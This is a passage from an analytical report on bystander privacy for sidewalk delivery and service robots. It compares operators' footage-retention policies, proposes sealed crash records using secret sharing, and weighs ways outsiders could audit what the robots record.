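*Data protection and Physical AI*, by the law firm CMS, argues that data minimisation for robots depends partly on how long the data is kept, and can't simply mean having no camera. Starship Technologies' *Privacy Policy* (2025), for delivery robots, and idealworks' *Data Privacy Statement*, for a warehouse robot, give fixed retention periods. Coco (2022) gives none for video in its privacy policy. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis, gives none either, and neither does Serve Robotics.

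| Operator | How long it keeps footage | Sound | Uses beyond running the robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starship Technologies | 30 days at most on the robot; 90 days for most uploads; longer for a "small minority" | None | Mapping, software testing, safety improvement |
| idealworks | 30 days at most on the robot, then 30 at most on the server | Not mentioned | Training, after removing people |
| Knightscope | 30 days at most on the robot; alert clips for the life of the contract | Intercom recordings | Research and product improvement |
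| Coco | No period for video | Not mentioned for robots | Later viewing for safety, quality and maintenance |
| Waymo | No fixed period | Microphones detect sirens, with safeguards against recording voices | Mapping, testing, research, product improvement |
| Serve Robotics | No fixed period | Recorded | AI training, mapping, movement modelling |

Starship's retention periods add up to as much as 120 days if a robot uploads a picture on the last possible day. Thirty days alone is ten times the 72 hours after which the EDPB expects stronger reasons for keeping footage. A passer-by can still work out when most of the pictures will be gone, but the exception for a small minority of images has no end date. Starship also lists low-resolution recordings and cameras that see only knee height and below among its safeguards, though it says these depend on how it uses the images.

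idealworks has the most detailed procedure. Its robot uploads images and then deletes its own copies. On the server, only the anonymisation software and the main administrator account can open them. The software blackens every person it detects and strips out the exact time and place. It then checks the picture again and deletes it if any part of a person remains. Pictures that pass go to a separate training store, with no stated time limit, and the server deletes any image still waiting for this treatment after 30 days.

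The second check uses the same kind of detection software as the original search, so both could easily miss someone in an odd posture and leave footage of them in the training store indefinitely. A check by a different detector, or by a thermal camera on the robot, would catch more people. idealworks also treats lidar and depth images as non-personal data, which is too lenient because software can recognise people well by their gait in lidar data.

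Waymo tells people in Europe that its cars may record their faces and number plates, and lets them ask for access or erasure. In the UK, it answers access requests with about 30 seconds of blurred video from the place and time the person gives, which is useful to someone who remembers the encounter precisely. Since Waymo can find and blur specific street video, it could presumably blur much of its stored video without waiting for requests.

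Coco's policy, dated May 2022, lists tracking, security and troubleshooting as the reasons for recording video and doesn't mention AI training. In March 2025, Coco announced a partnership that gives OpenAI real-world data from Coco's robots for training AI models, according to Dataconomy. The policy allows Coco to share anonymised data with third parties, so the partnership may comply with it, but a pedestrian who read the policy would not learn that data recorded about her might be used to train a model.

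### Serve's notice and its safety page

*Safety & privacy, first and always*, a page on Serve Robotics' website, states that the company collects "only what we need to navigate safely". However, its privacy notice of 19 October 2026 allows uses beyond navigation. The robots record video, audio, location and "pedestrian movement patterns", and Serve may use this data to defend itself against liability claims, map cities, train AI models and model human movement "for various applications". It may also share "marketing and analytics data" with authorised third parties.

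The sentence on the safety page may refer only to customers' personal details, since the page stresses protecting customer information. It would still mislead a pedestrian, because a robot can avoid her without modeling human movement for unspecified applications.

The notice gives no retention period for robot recordings. It lists what determines the period, including the need to defend claims, legal requirements and Serve's contracts with delivery partners, which passers-by can't read. Serve accepts that it, not Uber Eats or DoorDash, is responsible for this data, but it excludes information collected in public spaces from the state privacy rights it offers. The notice would therefore give the woman and her son no right to have Serve delete their footage.

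The notice is also inconsistent. A section for Californians lists safety, security, liability protection and operational improvement as the purposes of robot recordings, and only cloud storage providers and security vendors as recipients. It leaves out the AI training and the analytics partners that appear earlier. Serve Robotics already had all these terms in its notice of November 2025, so it didn't add them in response to the Chicago suits.

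Serve promises somewhat more in Australia, where an addendum that took effect in September 2026 overrides the main notice if the two conflict. Cameras there record or monitor continuously, but microphones record only when a safety-related event triggers them. Each robot carries visible notices with a QR code that links to the policy. Serve also promises not to use facial recognition or to market to people based on incidental footage. It says training there is for its own navigation, mapping and safety systems.

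These narrower terms suggest that a delivery robot doesn't need constant sound recording. Starship's robots record no sound, and the *Privacy Policy* of Robot.com, another delivery operator, states that the company keeps no audio recordings. The main notice doesn't explain when Serve's American robots record sound, so they may also use triggered microphones.

The addendum still sets no fixed retention period. Serve promises to destroy or de-identify personal information once it no longer reasonably needs it. The addendum also refers back to the purposes in the main notice, so it is unclear whether the broader uses are off limits in Australia. Serve expects to disclose data to service providers and group companies in Mexico, the Philippines and Colombia, whose work includes remote operation, so there are more places where a copy could be kept longer than it should be.

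### Footage for the Los Angeles police

Serve's recordings have already been used as evidence. In February 2023 the company learned that people had tried to steal one of its robots in Hollywood. They tried to load it into a box truck, but the robot drove off again, according to a Serve blog post quoted in KNX News' *LAPD addresses use of delivery robot footage claims*. Serve reported the attempt, and police arrested two men.

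404 Media's *Food Delivery Robots Are Feeding Camera Footage to the LAPD* draws on emails obtained through a public records request. In March 2023 a Serve employee, identified in other emails as the robot's remote driver, sent an officer a video file. In July, after a subpoena, the company uploaded camera footage and a letter stating the robot's cost. 404 Media reports that the men were convicted.

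404 Media describes the March email as proactive. Aduke Thelwell, Serve's head of communications, said police had asked the company to hand over video before it was deleted. She added that Serve routinely deletes camera footage unless there are compelling safety or security concerns, but didn't say how long it keeps footage first. The company's privacy policy at the time, dated April 2021, didn't cover video of passers-by.

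The LAPD told 404 Media that it knew of no similar incidents. The department stated in its *Clarification on robotics* (2023) that it received such footage only when the robot company was the victim of a crime. Chica Estrella, the detective on the case, wrote that there would have been no way to identify the perpetrators without the video.

She has a good argument for keeping that clip, but it doesn't justify keeping the rest of the day's video. A robot can detect when someone lifts or tilts it, so a trigger could have saved the footage of the attempted theft while the buffer overwrote the video of everyone the robot had passed that morning.

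Serve's current notice is stricter than its conduct in 2023. The company now promises to give robot recordings to police only in response to valid legal process, which appears to rule out an email like the one in March. It also promises reasonable efforts to notify affected people where the law allows, though it can hardly notify pedestrians it doesn't identify. In April 2026 the company told Semafor (*Robot companies contend with human mischief*, 2026) that it doesn't call the police or try to identify people who attack its robots unless the situation is dangerous. Coco, by contrast, reserves the right to share data for investigations of crimes against the company, and Starship may share limited data to prevent or detect crime.

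A company's promise to wait for a subpoena does little to protect bystanders when police want footage of somebody else. Police have obtained video from nearby Waymo cars to investigate hit-and-runs and other crimes, according to FindLaw. Some of those requests surely help victims, but a company that keeps a month of video can receive a demand for footage of any street its robots visited that month.

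### Do safety and improvement need broad purposes?

Operators have a reasonable case for some flexibility, because they can't always predict which footage will matter. Before releasing new software, engineers may want to run it on old recordings of difficult situations, such as a wheelchair user at a broken kerb. idealworks argues that its robots' surroundings differ from site to site, and that depth and lidar data aren't enough to adapt the software. *Scaling Physical AI for Sidewalk Autonomy* (Zhou, 2025), by Coco's chief AI scientist, presents the fleet's experience of city streets as the raw material for better robots.

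Useful new purposes can also appear after the data is collected. Coco built its sidewalk map to route its own robots. In April 2026 it announced that it would share the obstacle data with BlindSquare, an app that warns blind people about hazards roughly ten metres ahead. A ban on every unplanned use would have prevented this. But the app needs data about obstacles, such as a scooter lying on the sidewalk, not about the people walking past, so Coco could delete the video and still supply the app.

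The same applies to most training. idealworks trains on pictures with the people blacked out, and the experiments with blurred faces suggest that detectors of distant pedestrians lose almost no accuracy. An operator that needs recognisable people for a particular task can say which task. Starship's policy also suggests that an operator can test and improve its software with deletion deadlines on most of its footage, although the company doesn't publish figures on whether the deadlines slow its engineers down.

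"Improvement" is a poor basis for a deletion deadline because software can always be improved. Uber, which collects street data for self-driving cars, promises to store it only as long as necessary to train and improve self-driving models. This would allow the company to keep a pedestrian's picture for as long as it works on self-driving. *Vehicle User Privacy* (2024), from the driverless-car company Motional, similarly allows the company to use exterior video of people for product development, with no fixed period.

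Coco's map rule would also work better for footage. Each event record would expire after, say, 30 days unless an engineer renewed it and wrote down why. At ten triggers a day, the example robot produces 300 records a month, which an engineer could review in five hours at a minute each. With the loose trigger, the review would take 500 hours, so the company would have its own reason to tighten the trigger.

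## How can accidents be investigated if most footage is gone?

Deleting footage after 30 days gives an engineer enough time to look for a software fault, but most American states give an injured person two years or more to sue. If the operator has deleted the video by then, a pedestrian may have no way to show what happened. An operator that keeps all its footage for this reason stores pictures of thousands of people who were never in an accident.

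Keeping footage also favours whoever holds it. Serve Robotics records partly to defend itself against claims, but an injured pedestrian in Los Angeles might have to sue to see the video. An injured pedestrian in Australia could ask for a copy, and Serve aims to respond within 30 days. According to Serve's *Our commitments to accessibility*, when someone raises a concern, staff may consult internal logs, "available" sensor or video data and the accounts of the people involved.

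An investigator has to find out what the robot sensed, what its software concluded and why it moved. Video helps mainly with what the robot sensed, because it doesn't show the software's conclusions or reasons.

### What should an event record contain?

In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight data recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) explains that it would store the internal states of the software that checks a robot's actions against ethical rules, so that investigators could find out why the robot made a wrong decision.

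*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft standard. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour. Each entry has a timestamp and can include motor commands, actual motor positions, sensor readings and a code for the robot's latest decision, with a short reason such as "obstacle detected". An investigator can compare the commands with the actual positions to tell a software error from a jammed wheel. Like the example robot's video buffer, the recorder overwrites its oldest entries.

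The draft makes camera images and sound optional, but it also makes the sensor readings, motor data and decisions optional, so an operator could follow it and record little more than the time. The suggested rates are also too low for investigating a collision. The recorder would store motor and short-range sensor data every two seconds and an image every ten. At 1.4 metres a second, the example robot covers 2.8 metres between motor and sensor entries. Winfield and colleagues published the draft to invite comments, and a later version could easily close these gaps.

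Car crash recorders are a better guide to timing. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), a rule from the US road safety agency, covers the devices that save a car's speed, braking and throttle position around a crash. The original 2006 rule required two readings a second for the last five seconds before a crash. The agency's research found that this often missed important manoeuvres at junctions and before cars left the road. The new rule requires ten readings a second for the last 20 seconds.

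A record for the example robot could combine the two approaches:

| What the robot saves | Entries per second | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Time, position, software version, and whether a remote operator was steering | 10 | Who or what was in control |
| Commanded and measured wheel speed | 10 | Whether the robot did what its software told it to |
| Distance to the nearest surface in each direction | 10 | Whether something was in the way, even if the software missed it |
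| Type, position, speed and predicted path of each detected object | 10 | What the software had concluded |
| Each decision, with its reason | When it changes | Why the robot moved or stopped |
| Bumper and accelerometer readings | 100 | When the impact happened and how hard it was |

If the robot logs ten entries a second, it moves 14 centimetres between entries. It could save the entries from 20 seconds before an impact to 30 seconds after it, because investigators will also want to know whether the robot backed away, kept pushing or called for help. At 500 bytes an entry, those 50 seconds take up about 250 kilobytes, less than the single camera image in the draft standard's example. The video could start later, 15 seconds before the impact, which is the longest buffer the Swedish regulator said it could have accepted for ticket inspectors.

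The robot also has to save the record if a crash cuts its power. Car suppliers told NHTSA that the 20-second rule may require larger capacitors, which supply power long enough to move the data into permanent storage. A delivery robot hit by a car would need the same kind of backup power.

### One collision, three records

Suppose a man crosses two metres in front of the example robot and stops halfway to let a cyclist pass. The robot brakes late and hits his shin, and he falls and breaks his wrist. He says he was standing in plain view, but the company suggests he was looking at his phone.

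If the robot takes 0.3 seconds to react and then slows by two metres a second every second, its stopping distance is

1.4 × 0.3 + 1.4² ÷ (2 × 2) = 0.91 metres

The robot had more than enough room to avoid the man. Suppose the structured data shows that the software detected him immediately but predicted he would keep walking. The software took a second to correct the prediction, and by then he was only 0.6 metres away. The robot hit him at about 1.1 metres a second.

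The sequence lasted about 1.4 seconds. A recorder that saved an entry every two seconds could have missed all of it, while one that saved ten entries a second would have stored the wrong prediction about ten times.

| Question | Structured data | Redacted video | Full video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was the man? | Yes, if the software detected him or the robot saved raw distances | Roughly | Roughly |
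| Did the software detect him, and when? | Yes | No | No |
| Why didn't the robot brake sooner? | Yes, if it saved predictions and decisions | No | No |
| Had he stopped in plain view? | Only as the software estimated it | Yes | Yes |
| Where was he looking? | Only if the robot saved the angle of his head | No | Only before he came within 2.75 metres |
| Who else saw the accident? | No | Probably not | Perhaps |

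Structured data can be used to answer the most important questions here, but the software under investigation produced it. If that software had miscalculated the man's position, the record would contain the same mistake. The raw distances are a partial check, since a reading of 0.6 metres straight ahead shows that something was there.

Redacted video is a better check on his position, but it doesn't prove that the robot detected him, because the redaction software may use a different detector from the steering software. Engineers also need the original frames to replay the accident exactly, since the steering software might respond differently to a blurred man.

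Full video is of limited use for judging where he was looking. The example robot's camera is half a metre off the ground, and the top edge of its picture rises 240 ÷ 600 = 0.4 metres for every metre of distance. If a man's eyes are 1.6 metres up, they leave the picture when he is closer than (1.6 − 0.5) ÷ 0.4 = 2.75 metres. He crossed at two metres, so the video might show his face as he approached but not as he stopped. A phone held 1.2 metres up would still be in the frame, and blurring only his head would leave it visible.

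A child whose eyes are one metre above the ground stays in view until they are 1.25 metres away. Full video would therefore add the most information in accidents involving children, whose pictures also need the most protection.

Nobody knows yet which of these fields investigators would use. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) describes plans for three staged accidents, involving an assisted-living robot, an educational toy and an autonomous vehicle, with people playing the victims, witnesses and investigators. A similar exercise could give each of three teams a different kind of record and compare their conclusions.

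### Sealing the original

An operator can keep the full video without being able to watch it. When the bumper registers a hit, the robot makes a redacted working copy for the engineers and encrypts the original with a random key. It splits the key between the operator and an independent party, such as a city office, then erases the whole key from its memory.

The simplest way to split a key is to give the operator a random number and the independent party the difference between the key and that number. Neither party can learn anything about the key from its own number, and adding the two numbers restores the key. But if either party loses its number, nobody can open the video, and an operator that wants to hide what happened might delete its number.

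In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key into shares, such as three shares of which any two recover the key. Suppose the key is 7. The robot picks a random slope, say 5, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 5*x*. The three shares are the heights of the line at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 12, 17 and 22. Anyone with two of these points can draw the line and read off 7 at *x* = 0. A person with only one point can draw a line from it to any key. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that prevents a single share from narrowing down the key.

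The operator, the city office and a data protection regulator could hold one share each. The robot would encrypt each share so that only its holder can read it, because all three shares may have to travel over the operator's network.

An injured person, the operator or a safety authority could then ask to open the video, giving the time, place and reason. The independent party would log every request, including the ones it refuses, and check that an accident happened. After approving a request, it would obscure the people who weren't involved and give the same version to both sides. If nobody asks within the time allowed for a lawsuit, the holders would destroy their shares, making the video unreadable.

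This adds little footage. A robot that bumps into something once a month and seals 45 seconds of video each time would seal nine minutes a year. If 1,000 people pass the robot each day, those nine minutes would include about 11 people.

In comments to NHTSA, a group within the engineering association IEEE proposed a related system for cars, in which encrypted keys would protect crash data from tampering while still letting the vehicle's owner and anyone with a legal exception open it. That works fairly well for a car, because the data is mostly about the owner's driving. A delivery robot's owner is the company, so giving the owner the key would not help the man with the broken wrist.

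### Costs and abuses

The robot has to redact the working copy before it seals the original, so it can use only software fast enough to run on board. FM-Anonymize is more accurate, but it would take about 22 minutes on a desktop graphics card to redact 15 seconds of video at 30 frames a second. The independent party could run FM-Anonymize when it opens a clip, but the engineers would still have to work with the less accurately redacted copy. Someone also has to pay the independent party, keep its systems secure and answer requests.

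A bumper also misses accidents without contact, such as a woman falling as she jumps out of the robot's way. Serve Robotics puts a customer service number on its robots in raised lettering and braille, but a 60-second buffer would probably have overwritten her fall before she finished the call. A button on the robot that seals the buffer would fix this for anyone who can reach it. Pranksters would press it too, but the only result would be extra clips that nobody opens.

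The operator has the strongest reason to cheat. It could claim that the trigger failed whenever a video would hurt its case, or secretly keep an unsealed copy. The independent party can catch some failures to seal by comparing the bumper readings with the list of sealed clips. Detecting a secret copy requires evidence about the software running on the robot.

Outsiders could abuse the system too. A man trying to find his former partner might invent an accident on her street, so the independent party should release video only to people who can show they were involved. Police could get a court order for two of the shares, but they would find only the minutes around each bump. An independent party that depends on the operator's fees might approve whatever the operator asks. Publishing the number of requests and refusals would make this favouritism easier to spot.

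### Which records does the law require?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets safety requirements for machines, which would include the example robot. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended both laws in July. It postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, including automatic logging, as the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL notes. In the United States, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires named companies to report crashes that involve automated driving.

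| Duty | When it applies | What it covers | Images of people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, for high-risk uses such as biometrics and recruitment | From 2 December 2027 | Logs of events that help to trace risks, kept for at least six months | Only remote biometric identification systems have to log the input behind a match |
| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | Data on safety decisions by self-evolving software, kept for a year | Not required |
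| AI rules that the European Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 | Logs and serious-incident reports that match the AI Act's | The AI Act's general logging rules don't require them |
| US reports on automated vehicles | Now, until April 2028 | A report within five days if, for example, the vehicle hits a pedestrian | The order's text doesn't ask for them |
| US car event recorders | Phased in from 1 September 2028 to 1 September 2031 for most manufacturers | Speed, braking and throttle for 20 seconds before a crash | Not required |

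None of these duties would require the example robot to store a face. The European Union also restated in the 2026 amendments that data protection law applies to personal data processed under the AI Act. An operator therefore can't use its logging duties to justify keeping recognisable video if structured data would satisfy them.

The European rules may not help the man with the broken wrist either. Under the Machinery Regulation, records of safety decisions are kept only to show a national authority that the machine complies. The regulation's strictest checks, which require an outside assessment, apply to safety components with fully or partially "self-evolving" behaviour, according to a European Parliament summary. It is less clear whether this includes a model that stops learning before the robot leaves the factory. Under the 2026 amendments, software meant to prevent injuries counts as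 a safety component, but software that only makes a service more efficient generally doesn't.

The American order probably doesn't cover the collision, because it applies to vehicles made primarily for public roads and a sidewalk robot isn't one. The operator of a driverless car would normally have to tell NHTSA if the car damaged the example robot in a crosswalk, but the order probably wouldn't require a report if the robot broke a pedestrian's wrist.

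Even for cars, the reports contain only basic information, and NHTSA asks for more when it decides to investigate. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency kept the order unchanged for now and said it plans to make the order a permanent regulation. It declined to require independent verification of the reports, partly because checking would delay them. Cities that license delivery robots could require similar reports as a permit condition, with the structured data attached.

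## How could an outsider check that a robot records only what it should?

Even if a city made crash reports a condition of its permits, the operator would write them. The operator also owns the robot, the server and the logs, so an outsider starts with little more than the operator's own account of what the robot records about bystanders. CMS divides data minimisation for robots into which data a robot processes, at what resolution, for how long, where and in what form. An inspector can treat these as five claims, each of which needs different evidence.

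| Claim | Best evidence | What the inspector still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor captures little detail | The part number of the camera chip | That the rest of the fleet has the same parts |
| Redaction works | Volunteers who walk past the robot | Results in conditions nobody tested |
| The robot sends nothing else | Records of its network traffic, and attestation | That it has no second camera or computer |
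| The operator deletes footage on time | A log of destroyed encryption keys | That nobody copied the footage first |
| The operator doesn't reuse footage | Planted test patterns, and inspection of the training data | Nearly everything, unless a regulator gets inside |

The first claim is the easiest to check. An inspector can open the robot, read the camera chip's part number and look up whether the chip has only 256 pixels, a number that software updates can't change.

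### Walking past the robot

To test redaction, inspectors can send volunteers past a working robot and then search everything it stored or uploaded for a recognisable picture of them. They should score each encounter as a whole, rather than each picture separately as benchmarks do.

Suppose the software leaves a share *p* of people visible and the encounters are independent of each other. The probability that *n* encounters produce no miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, the inspectors need so many encounters that software with a 1% miss rate would get through without a miss at most 5% of the time:

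0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1

The inspectors therefore need 299 encounters without a miss, which takes about five hours at one encounter a minute. A test that allows one miss needs 473 encounters, and the inspectors have to choose between the two tests before they start.

A limit of 1% is not very strict. The example robot passes 1,000 people a day, so it could leave up to ten of them visible every day and still meet the limit. Testing for a limit of one person a day takes 2,995 encounters without a miss. Even the 299-encounter test often fails software that meets the 1% limit. Software with a true miss rate of 0.5% would fail it 78% of the time, and software with a rate of 0.1% would fail about one time in four.

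The inspectors need 299 different volunteers. Thirty people walking past ten times each would provide 300 encounters, but a detector that misses someone once will probably miss them all ten times. Suppose it always misses one person in 20, perhaps because of a certain head covering or posture. A group of 30 has a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of including none of those people, so about one such test in five would give a perfect score to software that exposes 5% of the public.

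The result also holds only for conditions like those in the test, so an operator that passes on a sunny afternoon has not shown that its robots would pass at dusk or in rain. Testing adults, children and wheelchair users separately in daylight, at dusk and in rain would take nine tests, or 2,691 encounters. That is expensive for a city but cheap for a company with hundreds of robots.

Inspectors should take robots off the street without warning, since an operator given notice could install more careful software for the inspection. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner when their software recognised an emissions test.

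Inspectors also have to search all of the robot's storage, including parts not meant for video. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), a security study of consumer robots, describes a Hookii robot lawnmower that held more than 8.4 gigabytes of data, including camera images, 3D maps of the property, and core dumps. Core dumps are crash reports that copy a program's working memory, and they could contain sharp camera frames. If the robot encrypts its storage, the inspectors need the operator's keys to search it.

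### Watching the network

An inspector can connect a robot to a network they control and record when it sends data, how much and to which address. Encryption normally hides the contents, so the inspector can't see whether a message contains a battery reading or a face.

In an earlier paper with the same main title, *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) got around this by recording messages inside the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, just before its software encrypted them. In a ten-minute session, the G1 sent a report of about 4.6 kilobytes every five minutes, covering its battery, the temperature and force in each joint, its orientation, and which services were running. The abstract calls the robot a covert surveillance node, but the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't confirm that sound or video left it.

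An inspector can still learn something from the amount of traffic without decrypting it. If the example robot sent only reports of that size, they would total about 770 kilobytes in a 14-hour day, the size of perhaps 15 small pictures, so the inspector could rule out video. Face measurements would be harder to rule out, because the 128 numbers that I-Pic uses for a face fit into 512 bytes.

Heavy traffic is harder to interpret. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also report a rate of about 1.03 megabits a second to one of the servers, more than 8,000 times what the five-minute reports require. That would be enough for low-quality video, but it could also come from short bursts, and they don't explain the difference. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), a full account of the same robot, is more definite that sound and pictures reach outside servers. Mayoral-Vilches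 works for Alias Robotics, a security company that develops the AI tools both papers recommend, so the narrower finding is safer to rely on.

To check what a robot records, an outsider needs physical access to it. One researcher took a robot apart, copied its complete file system, reverse-engineered its encryption and monitored its connections while it ran. Anyone can do this to a robot they have bought, but delivery companies don't sell theirs to the public. A city could require operators to hand over a randomly chosen robot for testing as a condition of their permits.

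Network monitoring can also miss a whole connection. The Hookii lawnmower had a data channel that didn't use the owner's Wi-Fi and couldn't be turned off by any documented setting, so a household that monitored its router would have seen only part of the traffic. Delivery robots normally use mobile networks, which outsiders can't monitor. Inspectors would have to put the robot in a shielded room with their own base station and leave it there long enough to catch any upload that the software delays until night.

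Security also varies a great deal between manufacturers, so a good result for one robot is little evidence about another. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of four-legged robots, reports that Boston Dynamics' Spot is widely treated as the benchmark. It also lists a flaw in Unitree's older Go1 that let outsiders watch through the robot's cameras without logging in.

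A network test also can't find failures on the server. When Azdoufal reached thousands of DJI vacuums, the encryption between the robots and the servers was intact, according to TechRadar's *Tinkerer accidentally gets access to thousands of DJI Romo robot vacuums*. Lichtenberg observes that AI coding tools like the one Azdoufal used let people with less technical knowledge find such flaws. This helps intruders but also makes independent testing easier.

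### Checking which software is running

An inspector can get around the encryption problem by reading the robot's software, provided they know the robot runs that software. Secure boot partly ensures this. The robot's main chip contains a public key, and at start-up it runs only programs with a matching signature. This stops a thief from installing other software, but not the operator, who can sign any program.

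Attestation lets someone else check. It usually works like this:

1. The chipmaker puts a secret key into each chip, which never releases it, and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. As the robot starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of each program before running it. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short number that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the program.
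3. The chip combines each fingerprint with the previous ones in a running record, which software can't reset without restarting the robot.
4. The inspector sends the robot a random number.
5. The chip signs the random number together with the running record. Because the number is new each time, the robot can't reuse yesterday's answer.
6. The inspector checks the signature against the chipmaker's certificate and compares the record with the one that the approved software should produce.

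Someone must have read the approved software, and a company may not want to publish it. A testing laboratory could read it in confidence and publish only the fingerprint. But every update changes the fingerprint, so a company that updates its robots weekly would need 52 reviews a year. Engineers can reduce this work by putting the code that redacts frames and controls exports into a small separate program that rarely changes, and by wiring the camera so that only this program can read it. The laboratory then doesn't have to review the steering software.

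*Vronicle* (2021) applies the idea to video by running each editing step in a sealed area of a processor, which certifies the program that did the editing. The system is fast enough for offline use and much faster than the purely mathematical proofs of its time. A similar design on a robot's own processor could probably keep up with live redaction, because the hardware does little besides running the ordinary software and signing the result.

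The chip's report covers only the software on its own computer. If the operator connects a second camera to a second computer, the first computer still passes, so somebody has to inspect the hardware as well. Attestation also can't detect a copy that the operator later makes on its server. Approved software will pass every check even if it has a bug, and an intruder who takes over a running program may leave the start-up record unchanged.

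The operator could also cheat by relaying the inspector's random number from a robot on the street to an honest robot in the depot, which would sign it. Registering each robot's public key with its permit would prevent this, because the signature would not match the key registered for the robot on the street.

### Proving that a picture was redacted correctly

Sony, Leica and Nikon have begun to build cameras that digitally sign their pictures, following a standard from an industry coalition called C2PA (Greiner, Mowery and Soni, 2026, *HyperVerITAS*). Anyone with the camera's public key can then check that a picture came from that camera and that nobody has changed it. But redacting a picture, for example by blurring it, changes it, so it no longer matches its signature.

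A *zero-knowledge proof* can restore the link between an edited picture and its signed original. It is a piece of data that lets a checker confirm that a statement is true without learning the secret behind it. The operator proves that it has an original with a valid camera signature, and that applying a particular edit to that original gives the published picture. The checker never receives the original and doesn't have to trust the editing software.

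Solid fill suits these proofs because it takes only simple arithmetic. For every pixel,

published value = keep × original value + fill

where "keep" is 1 outside the covered area and 0 inside it. Take a row of four pixels with the values 12, 200, 90 and 45, where the middle two belong to a face. With a grey fill of 128, the published row is 12, 128, 128, 45. The operator publishes the keep and fill values, and the proof ties the result to the signed original without disclosing the 200 and the 90.

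Converting a picture to greyscale is harder to prove because the results have to be rounded. VerITAS, an earlier system by Datta, Chen and Boneh, publishes the rounding errors, and Greiner and colleagues warn that a dishonest checker could use them to reconstruct the original very closely. Their own system hides the errors. Blurring also involves rounding, so a proof that published the errors could let a checker reconstruct a blurred face.

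Greiner and colleagues compared several systems for proving that a picture had been correctly cropped to half its size, using a laptop with 36 gigabytes of memory. They describe redaction as the same kind of operation as cropping, but built only cropping and greyscale. The table shows their results for the smallest picture, which is about half a megapixel, or 1.7 times the size of the example robot's frame. *VIMz* (Dziembowski, Ebrahimi and Hassanizadeh, 2025) describes the system of the same name, which needs little memory.

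| System | Time to make the proof | Memory | Size of the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperVerITAS, fastest version | 3.6 s | 2.0 GB | 65 MB | 1.3 s |
| HyperVerITAS, compact version | 16.1 s | 6.4 GB | 49 KB | 3.1 s |
| VerITAS | 24.6 s | 10.9 GB | 781 KB | 1.5 s |
| VIMz | 150.9 s | 1.6 GB | 10 KB | 0.1 s |

Larger pictures take longer. The fastest version needed 14 seconds for two megapixels and 58 seconds for 8.4 megapixels, close to what one of Neo's cameras records. At 33 megapixels, it needed 6.7 minutes and 27 gigabytes of memory.

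Proofs are therefore still too slow for live video. At 30 frames a second, the fastest version would take 108 seconds for each second of half-megapixel video. Systems designed for video are also too slow. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level IVC*, needed at least 68.9 seconds to prove the greyscale conversion of a single 720p frame (0.9 megapixels) on an eight-core processor, and they describe their system as offline. Unlike proofs of single pictures, it also proves the order of the frames. A system that exploits the way H.264 compresses video takes about 2.4 hours for two minutes of 720p, or 72 times the length of the clip, and Bai and colleagues found that it used at least 37 gigabytes of memory. In August 2026 Frolov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zk-Cinema*, presented more efficient ways to represent video edits, with performance they call competitive with earlier systems.

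Proofs are more practical for event records. A 15-second clip at 30 frames a second has 450 frames, so the fastest version would take 27 minutes and produce 29 gigabytes of proofs. The compact version would take two hours and produce 22 megabytes. A company could reasonably do this for the few collisions where someone disputes the redacted video, to show that nobody altered anything outside the grey areas.

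A correct proof establishes only that the software covered certain pixels and left the rest alone, so it can be correct even if the detector missed a face. The operator also needs the sharp original to make the proof, so it has to keep each frame for longer than if the robot overwrote it immediately. Proving everything would therefore work against data minimisation.

The camera's signed record can itself compromise privacy, because it may include where the camera took the picture. In *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Awan and Collomosse (2026) replace the location with a proof that it lies within a certain distance of a public reference point. Their software makes the proof in seconds, and anyone can check it in milliseconds. A robot company could use this to show that a clip came from the area around a collision without giving the address of the nearest house.

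### Deletion and reuse

Nobody can prove from the outside that a company has deleted a video, because copying a file leaves no mark on the original. An inspector who finds an empty disk can't tell whether a copy exists on another one. Outsiders can only prove that a company kept footage it should have deleted, for example when one that promises to delete footage after 30 days produces a 90-day-old clip in a lawsuit.

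Destroying the keys that protect a robot's footage makes deletion easier to check. Suppose a secure chip creates these keys, never releases them, and signs a log entry whenever it creates or destroys one. Each entry includes the fingerprint of the previous entry, and the company publishes the latest fingerprint every day, so it can't quietly rewrite the log later. After the first month, the example robot's log should show three purpose keys created and three destroyed every day. If only two were destroyed one day, an inspector would notice, and the company would have to explain why, perhaps by citing a lawsuit that required it to keep the footage.

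With such a log, the inspector no longer has to trust the company indefinitely. But anyone who could watch the footage during the 30-day retention period could also have copied it, and the log would not show it.

Misuse for training is harder to detect. Researchers have tried to use *membership inference* to find out whether a model was trained on a particular picture. This relies on models often being more confident about examples they have seen before. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that these tests frequently flag pictures that merely resemble a training example. They imagine an auditor presenting such a result in court, and the company discrediting it by showing how often the test is wrong about similar pictures. A robot that films the same street every day collects thousands of similar pictures, so a test could easily flag pictures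 of the woman and her son when the company had trained only on pictures of their neighbours.

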